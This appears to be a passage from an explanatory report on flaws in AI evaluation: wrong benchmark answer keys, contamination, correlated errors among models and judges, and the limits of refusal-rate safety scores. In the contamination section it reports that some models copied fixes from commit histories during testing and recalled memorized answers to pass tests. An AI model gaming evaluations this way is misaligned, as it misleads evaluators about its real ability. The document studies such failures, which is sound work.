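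If the second or third premise fails, the program rejects correct answers. A wrong stored answer does more damage because the program then also accepts a wrong answer, as it would if someone had typed 11:05. A test suite can likewise reject correct code if it requires something the task didn't specify, or accept broken code if it never runs the broken part.

### Scores above the share of correct references

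If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 90%. A model that scores 94% must have reproduced at least 40% of the wrong answers, and an evaluator who doesn't know about the errors will think it is the better model.

Let *w* be the share of references that are wrong, *a* the share of the other questions that a model gets right, and *m* the share of the wrong references that it reproduces. Its score is

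$$S=(1-w)a+wm$$

A model that reproduces none of the errors in the reference answers can score at most 1 − *w*. To score higher, it has to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers, or to have seen the answers.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the project's code, and must write a patch that passes hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix. OpenAI had engineers vet the tasks in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). The counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

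| Flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation. | 49 | The tests for a fix to Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report doesn't mention. |
| The tests require behaviour that the task doesn't describe. | 26 | The developers' patch to SymPy dealt with three bugs. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. |
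| Other | 7 | |

Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and the true share may well be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, was previously confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, but it now labels its page on *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

The audit was also much more likely to find strict tests than lax ones. It started from tasks that o3 often failed, and o3 would usually have passed a task whose tests accept bad code.

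OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Besides strict tests, the reviewers found prompts that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and "low-coverage" tests that let incomplete fixes through. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, low coverage was the issue the engineers named most often.

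If the low-coverage tasks are left out of the engineers' count, about 25% of the benchmark's tasks have flaws that can make a correct patch fail. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a similar result from an independent audit, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Yet the best models' pass rate on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model must have passed about 5% of the benchmark in spite of such flaws. It may have inferred what the tests required from the project's naming conventions, or it may have memorized the answers.

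### Errors in questions for experts

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression, so the scoring program can compare values rather than wording. The program therefore accepts most correct answers that are written differently from the reference, but it still marks a correct answer wrong if the reference itself is wrong.

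Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 FrontierMath problems on 12 June 2026 and removed another 12, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). That means 42% had errors. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes the errors as "small but critical". Neither page distinguishes errors in the questions from errors in the answers.

Earlier estimates of the error rate were far lower. When Epoch AI had mathematicians review a random sample a second time, they found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Later, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. It treated a further 20% as probably too hard for the models of the time. If 42% of the problems had errors, all of that 20% could have been faulty. An AI-assisted review changed the estimate. By 11 May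 2026, it had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 expert questions from many fields, and sorted the errors by type. It certified 668 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some questions were ambiguous, rested on a false premise or lacked a condition needed to solve them. Some reference answers were wrong, incomplete or too vague to check.

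The questions outside the 668 did not necessarily all have wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer was wrong. If those items account for the whole gain, they make up between 18% and 33% of the questions scored. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the experts who made the final decisions worked with answers and suggested repairs from frontier models. This could have tilted the new reference answers towards those such models already give.

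### Code that passes but isn't acceptable

To find bad work that passes a test suite, someone has to review the work that passed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did this for SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers (developers who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed patches to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. Five models had written the patches, for 95 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests.

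METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To account for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their pass rates on the tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

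How serious this is depends on the target property. The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or because they broke other code, so the tests had accepted code that didn't work. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Those patches may work, so "half" overstates how often passing code is faulty. Not all the objections were minor, though. When METR counted a patch as good if a maintainer thought it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

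The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and current models may do better.

METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they found a mergeable patch for only one task. This rate is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, and its engineers asked whether the tests could reject a working patch. METR asked whether a particular failed patch was fit to merge, which is a stricter standard. METR's sample is also so small that the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

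### Answers the model has already seen

Even if every reference answer is correct, a model may match it only because it remembers the answer. *Contamination* means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its bug reports and fixes come from public code that AI developers use for training.

OpenAI tested whether three models could recall SWE-bench Verified tasks by having GPT-5, a fourth model, question them over 15 turns per task. All three had strong recall of at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced Django's fix for a bug in username checking, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word.

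Recalling a fix under questioning doesn't prove that a model relies on memory when it solves the task. GPT-5.2 provided stronger evidence by solving 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. Contamination can therefore help a model pass strict tests by supplying details that the task leaves out. This example is slightly weaker evidence of contamination because an experienced Django developer might also know the release notes.

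One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, recounts an early example by Narayanan and Kapoor. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that the programming site Codeforces had added before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones added later.

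Another way to check for contamination is to keep some answers secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of it, but Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. On the hardest tier, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the check gives no real sign of contamination, but it could easily have missed a modest amount because solutions to only 20 of the hardest problems were withheld.

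A newer Epoch benchmark avoids the problem by using unsolved questions. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems with no known solution as of August 2026, so a model trained only on data from before then can't have learned a solution. For later models, Epoch can drop the problems that someone solved before the models' training data ended. But with no stored answer to match, somebody has to check the solution itself.

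Models can also find answers during the test. The company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### When the ranking survives

In any check, errors that lower both models' scores equally needn't change their ranking. After the corrections to FrontierMath, for example, Epoch AI found that all the models scored higher but their ranking was similar.

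If no model reproduces any wrong references, *m* is zero and every score is (1 − *w*)*a*, which preserves the order. If model B reproduces more of the errors than model A, however, it overtakes A when

$$w(m_B-m_A)>(1-w)(a_A-a_B)$$

Here are two pairs of models on a benchmark where 10% of the references are wrong.

| Model | Right on sound questions | Wrong references reproduced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
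| A | 80% | 0% | 72.0% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 57.0% |
| C | 99% | 0% | 89.1% |
| D | 97% | 30% | 90.3% |

B and D each gain three points by reproducing errors in the references. This doesn't change B's rank, because B is far behind A, but it puts D ahead of C. The real differences between models are small near the maximum score, so a few wrong references can reverse their order. With more wrong references, lower-scoring models can be misranked too. If 42% of the references are wrong, a model can make up a ten-point deficit by reproducing 14 percentage points more of them than its rival.

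FrontierMath's ranking could therefore have changed a good deal, but it didn't, probably because the models reproduced few of the errors in the answer key. A model that reasons correctly about a hard problem is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong integer as the key. On SWE-bench, by contrast, a model can pass a flawed test because it has memorized the project, and models differ in what they have memorized. OpenAI found that models were more likely to pass a task if it had appeared in their training data.

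The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks, in the six months before OpenAI published its audit. At least 82 tasks have flawed tests, so better recall of those tasks could in principle account for the entire rise. Rescoring the same patches without those 82 tasks would show how much of the rise remains.

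## Agreement among repeated answers, models and judges

When evaluators have no reference answer to score against, they often compare answers with each other and take agreement as a sign of truth. They may ask one model the same question several times, which tests its *self-consistency*, or ask several models. They may also have a model judge score the answers, and trust it because its verdicts usually match those of human raters.

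### Why agreement can indicate truth

Suppose two pupils at opposite ends of a classroom both write that 42 × 42 is 1,764. They are probably right, because there are many possible wrong answers and two pupils working separately would seldom make the same mistake. If one copied from the other, the teacher learns nothing new from the second answer. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 applies similar reasoning to votes, and it too assumes that errors are independent. If that holds and every voter is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added.

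Take two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 15% of questions | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% | 20% |
| They disagree | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 94% | 83% | 80% |

If *q* is the share of questions that both models get wrong, they are both right on 0.6 + *q*, and the share of agreed answers that are right is

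$$\frac{0.6+q}{0.6+2q}$$

If two models are each correct 80% of the time and share all their errors, an answer they agree on is still only 80% likely to be correct. The models also agree most often in this case, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that agreement makes an answer more likely to be correct.

Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness on yes-or-no questions because two wrong answers always match. With three equally likely wrong options, two independent wrong answers would match only a third of the time, and 98% of agreed answers would be right.

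### One model asked repeatedly

Asking a model the same question again can only reveal errors that vary between runs. If a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in 60% of runs, a majority vote over 101 runs will be wrong about 98% of the time. Extra runs make the vote more likely to match the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is true.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Their method has four steps:

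1. Sample about ten answers to the same question from the same model, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. A language model makes these comparisons.
3. Add up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group. A simpler version just counts the answers.
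4. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of group *c*, the semantic entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

One of their examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gives the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If six of ten answers named G12C and four named G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

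The researchers used the *AUROC* to measure how well low entropy identifies correct answers. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on the exact wording. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and are now old.

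Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary". They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained a common misconception, and say the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". In a blog post, their research group, OATML (2024), also excludes cases where training doesn't carry over to a new setting and cases of "deliberate" deception. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

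Other papers leave out these limits. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, interprets low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding", although the method doesn't check answers against any document. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Such a gate could stop a dose that changes from run to run, but it would let through a wrong dose that the model gives every time.

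Later work suggests that such stable errors are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's top answer. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors, so a larger share of their errors were self-consistent.

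Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This gap nearly follows from the definition, since answers that all agree have almost no entropy. Tan and colleagues also sampled with less randomness than Farquhar and colleagues, which probably made more errors look self-consistent.

Training can make answers more uniform without making them more accurate. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, the set of misleading questions on which GopherCite did badly. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so semantic entropy couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. With Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1% of questions before the model was tuned to follow instructions and on 28.5% afterwards. With a tuned Mistral model, this happened on only 1% of questions, so tuning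 doesn't always have this effect. A looser method of grouping answers raised the 40% figure to 79%.

Liu found that when all ten answers agreed, a measure based on the probabilities of individual tokens still carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.60. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a more elaborate detector of this type for cases where semantic entropy fails.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, asked each question twice with different documents. An error on one version made an error on the other 3 to 10.7 times as likely, depending on the model. The paper concludes that most errors come from stable false beliefs. But some questions may be hard in both versions, and a model that guessed on those would show the same pattern.

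### Errors that models share

A second model can catch an error that the first model repeats, if it doesn't make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, pairs did so 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 71 models on another, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

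The comparison with random choice exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this using 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they estimated chance agreement from how often the other 36 models gave matching wrong answers to the same question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining agreement averaged about 0.14. It was about the same for the pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts were most similar in meaning as for the least similar pairs. Choosing models whose open-ended answers differ may therefore not reduce shared errors much.

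An evaluator deciding whether to believe an answer that models agree on should still use the uncorrected rate. If two models choose the same wrong option because it is tempting, their agreement is just as misleading as if they had learned the error from the same data.

AI systems also agree on wrong answers in medical cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven systems difficult cases from real patients, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Six of the seven recommended the same operation for a patient who needed treatment without surgery. The benchmark consists of edge cases where frontier models fail, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often systems agree on an error in ordinary practice. Across all 32 cases, pairs of systems both passed or both failed 74% of the time, only moderately more than the 67% expected if they failed independently.

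The correlation can also look higher than it is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of that correlation is unavoidable. Scoring mistakes also raise the measured correlation, because every model that gives the right answer then appears to make the same error. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that failures were positively correlated across six labs under two scoring methods, but the size of the correlation depended on the method.

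Agreement among models is a good sign of correctness on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems. They were marked unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, but two of those six answers were correct and in a form that the grader didn't accept. On another of the six, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole, while the reference gave the same quantity per gram. Mathematical answers are usually specific numbers, so unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same one, whereas a shared convention leads every model to the same answer.

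Tan and colleagues likewise found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also consistent errors for a larger Llama model. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' figures of 42% and 60%, because they looked only at questions that both models got wrong and that had a short list of answer options.

### How much a panel of judges adds

Evaluators often use several models as judges and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to say whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

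$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only about 2.6.

Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 290 of those (90.9%). If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the 29 wrong answers may be defensible readings.

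Two other papers apply the same formula. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight judges with current frontier models at picking the better of two responses.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
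| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier judges come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding a judge from a second company is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small judges were much less accurate.

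Effective votes measure how independent the judges are, and a panel with more of them is not necessarily more accurate. On RewardBench, a general test of judges, the three frontier models had the fewest effective votes in the table but reached 93% by majority vote, the best result Hossain and colleagues report there. Adding weaker judges increased the number of effective votes and lowered accuracy. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, while Kohli's panel matched its best judge on one dataset and did worse on two others.

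Counting every vote as separate evidence also makes differences between systems look more certain than they are. In one set of simulated comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a test that counted votes this way found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair of responses as one observation.

### Judges and human raters

Evaluators usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. This rate can be high by chance. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged groundedness on the 320 FACTS responses, it matched the human raters on 243, or 76%. A judge that passed every response would have matched them on 252, or 79%.

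*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected from how often each side passes responses, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

It is 0.31 for Gemini and 0 for the judge that passes everything.

A judge can also have high average agreement with experts and still fail on hard items. Suppose it agrees with them on 98% of 900 easy items and 55% of 100 hard ones. Its overall agreement is 94%, but on the hard items it does little better than chance. If developers use the judge to compare strong models that all handle the easy items well, the result depends on the hard ones. The three frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study averaged 92% on RewardBench but only 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences collected for safety training. Their majority vote reached 68%.

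Model judges also tend to favour long and polished answers, and a judge with this bias can still agree closely with human raters. If raters prefer the longer answer in 80% of test pairs, a program that always picks the longer answer agrees with them 80% of the time and fails on every pair where they prefer the shorter one. Tang and colleagues guard against this by hiding a single flaw in a conversation and keeping the flawed turn similar to the others in length and tone. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw.

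Judges can also favour their own outputs, as they did in FACTS Grounding, or those of related models. Kim and colleagues show how shared errors can produce this bias without a preference for a familiar style. They used one model as the judge, with its own answers as the answer key for other models. The judge counted any mistake it shared with a weaker model as correct, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

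Even perfect agreement with human raters shows only that a judge is as reliable as they are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found that the relevance of legal answers to the question was negatively correlated with their correctness (−0.46). A judge could therefore agree with raters who went by relevance and still reward false answers. However, the study's model judge and its legal experts, who scored the answers blind, both closely reproduced the ranking of models by correctness. This supports using the judge to rank models, but is weaker evidence that any single verdict is correct.

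### What disagreement shows

Disagreement between answers is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If a model gives G12C as a drug's target in one run and only G12D in another, at least one answer is wrong. An evaluator can conclude this without knowing the right answer or assuming that errors are independent.

In the two-model example, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. This is still true when the models share errors, but disagreement then reveals fewer of their errors. The first model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. Disagreement with the second model reveals 16 of these errors if the models' errors are independent, 5 if both models are wrong on 15 questions, and none if all errors are shared.

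Consistency checks are therefore better for deciding which answers to reject, or to send to a person, than for deciding which to accept. Rejecting every answer on which the two models disagree would discard some correct ones, since the first model is right on half of those questions. Differences between answers are also evidence of error only if the answers contradict each other. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method separated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 from answers that gave 1 October 1998, and so flagged an error where there was none. *ClinEdge* reports that some systems gave different answers to the same case on different dates. If two diagnoses exclude each other, at least one is wrong, but two different treatment plans may both be acceptable.

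Rewording a question can expose errors that repeating it would miss. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right under an equivalent wording from those that recur under every wording. It calls the recurring errors confabulations, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the term. An evaluator needs evidence from outside the model to find these recurring errors.

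## Refusal rates and benchmark scores as evidence of safety

The safety of an answer often depends on who asked for it, while its truth seldom does. An explanation of how to open a locked door without a key helps someone who is locked out, but it also helps a burglar. The harm also depends on how many burglars ask, whether they could have found the method elsewhere, and what they do once inside. Safety is therefore a property of a system in use, including its users and surroundings, and an evaluator with only a model and a list of prompts can't observe most of it.

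Instead, evaluators often measure the *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model declines. This is evidence of safety because, other things being equal, a model that readily helps burglars is worse than one that doesn't. But the refusal rate is several steps removed from the harm people care about.

### From a harm to a score

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes safety scores as proxies of proxies. Suppose an evaluator worries that stalkers will use an assistant to find people who have moved away from them.

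| Step | What the evaluator does | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to scenario | Chooses one way it could happen: a man asks for his former partner's address. | Other routes, such as a message to her friends that the assistant writes for him |
| Scenario to prompt | Writes "Find out where my ex-girlfriend lives now." | The stalker who says he is a courier with a parcel for her |
| Prompt to output | Runs the prompt once and gets "I can't help with that." | What the model would do after five more attempts |
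| Output to score | Records a pass. | The difference in severity between this request and one for a rude joke, which counts the same |

From a score of 100% on such prompts, the evaluator learns that the model refuses stalkers who announce themselves.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 81% of them, the designers test only risks that they defined in advance, and just two benchmarks look for kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Because 68% use single exchanges, they can't detect a model that complies with a harmful request on the sixth attempt. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and present the counts as trends rather than exact figures. Some of these design choices make sense, since fixed prompts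 and pass marks make models easier to compare.

### How often people ask

An average refusal rate also ignores how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that fall into the category:

$$\text{exposure}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}$$

The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark based on risk categories in regulations and company policies, and the prevalence figures come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Both models in the table are from 2024, so the figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current systems.

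| Category | Prevalence | Claude 3 Haiku: refusal rate | Claude 3 Haiku: exposure | GPT-4o: refusal rate | GPT-4o: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.978 | 0.00001 | 0.811 | 0.00009 |
| Hate | 0.0014 | 0.951 | 0.00007 | 0.682 | 0.00045 |
| Violence | 0.0079 | 0.848 | 0.0012 | 0.489 | 0.0040 |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.806 | 0.0115 | 0.500 | 0.0297 |

GPT-4o refuses requests for sexual content slightly more often than requests for violence, but its exposure is about seven times as high for sexual content because people request it much more often. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates for the two categories differ by four percentage points, while its exposures differ by a factor of nearly ten.

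The main text of the paper swaps the refusal rates and exposures for violence and sexual content, so Haiku's values for these categories don't follow from the formula given there. The table uses the figures from the paper's appendix, where the arithmetic works.

Yu and colleagues say that this weighting preserves the ranking of models, but that is only guaranteed within one category, where the weight is the same for every model. Across the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of requests on average and the small Llama 3 8B refuses 83%, yet Llama has the lower total exposure, at 0.014 compared with 0.020 for Opus. The ranking changes because Opus refuses only 69% of requests for sexual content, by far the most common kind, while Llama refuses 80%.

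The exposure figures are rough because *WildChat* contains a larger share of toxic messages than similar collections, and because the formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark requests. Exposure also doesn't measure harm. An adult who asks for an erotic story and gets one may come to no harm, while one useful answer to a would-be bomber could lead to deaths.

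A perfect score doesn't rule out failures, because a model that refuses all of 100 test prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. The formula nonetheless gives an exposure of zero to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which both score 1.00 on violence, adult content and child sexual abuse in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of the benchmark. If 5.93% of queries ask for sexual content, a 3% failure rate would mean one failure in about 560 queries, a higher exposure than Haiku's for violence.

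### How many people, and with what consequence

Yu and colleagues also tested current chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. A model judge rated the replies on five aspects of good support, such as whether they build trust. In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below "good" 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimated the monthly interactions at 46,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. After weighting for severity and for how far the replies fell short, they estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had about 14 times as much potential for harm.

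GPT-5.6 Sol had about 20 times the interactions but 14 times the potential harm, so it did somewhat better per conversation. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation, while a health authority deciding which company to call first needs the total. Neither can rely heavily on these numbers, because the totals depend on assumptions about usage and the judge exactly matched an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled replies.

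Severity can matter even more than popularity. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a platform that handles 3.65 million queries a year. On HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the copyright items when testers added known tricks for getting round its safeguards. The researchers start from that rate and assume that 1% of real queries use such tricks, that 0.2% of infringements end in a lawsuit, and that a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

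But the typical award is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and a few awards run into the millions. If awards are roughly log-normal, the average is about $400,000, and the expected cost rises to about $180,000 with the same 0.6% failure rate. Yu and colleagues offer their calculation only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and they had to treat every such trick as an attempt to obtain copyrighted text.

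### What a HarmBench score measures

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five benchmarks into a single safety score. Four of the five contain harmful requests, and in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether those four measure a single tendency to refuse such requests. On three of them, the leaderboard's 81 models pass 92% to 94% of the items on average, which leaves little room to tell the models apart. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average is 67%.

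The researchers analysed 398 HarmBench items. Of these, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. If one tendency explained the results, an evaluator could predict whether a model passes an item from the strength of that tendency and the features of the item. In the basic form of this idea, which comes from educational testing, the probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

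$$P_{ij}=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

Here *θ<sub>i</sub>* is the model's tendency to refuse, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the item's difficulty, and *a<sub>j</sub>* measures how sharply the item separates models with a strong tendency from those with a weak one. The function *σ* turns the result into a probability. The alternative gives each model three tendencies, one for each group of items.

Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and compared how well the two approaches predicted them. They used *log-loss*, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the actual result. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.69. The best version with one tendency scored 0.322 and the version with three scored 0.258, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 72% and 77% for the actual results. The three-tendency version scored better in all five random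 splits of the data.

The copyright items matter most here. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training. Suppose model A reproduces every copyrighted text but refuses all 298 other requests, while model B reproduces none of the texts but helps with 100 of the others. Both pass 298 of 398 items and score 75%, although B complies with a third of the requests for things like cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

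Without the copyright items, separate tendencies for direct and contextual requests still predicted outcomes slightly better than a single tendency, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This raises the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome by only about one percentage point.

Mixing the groups also affects comparisons between companies. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on their overall tendency to refuse, they still differed on 13 items. When the researchers matched the models within each group of items, only one difference remained. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and the closer matching may have hidden some real differences.

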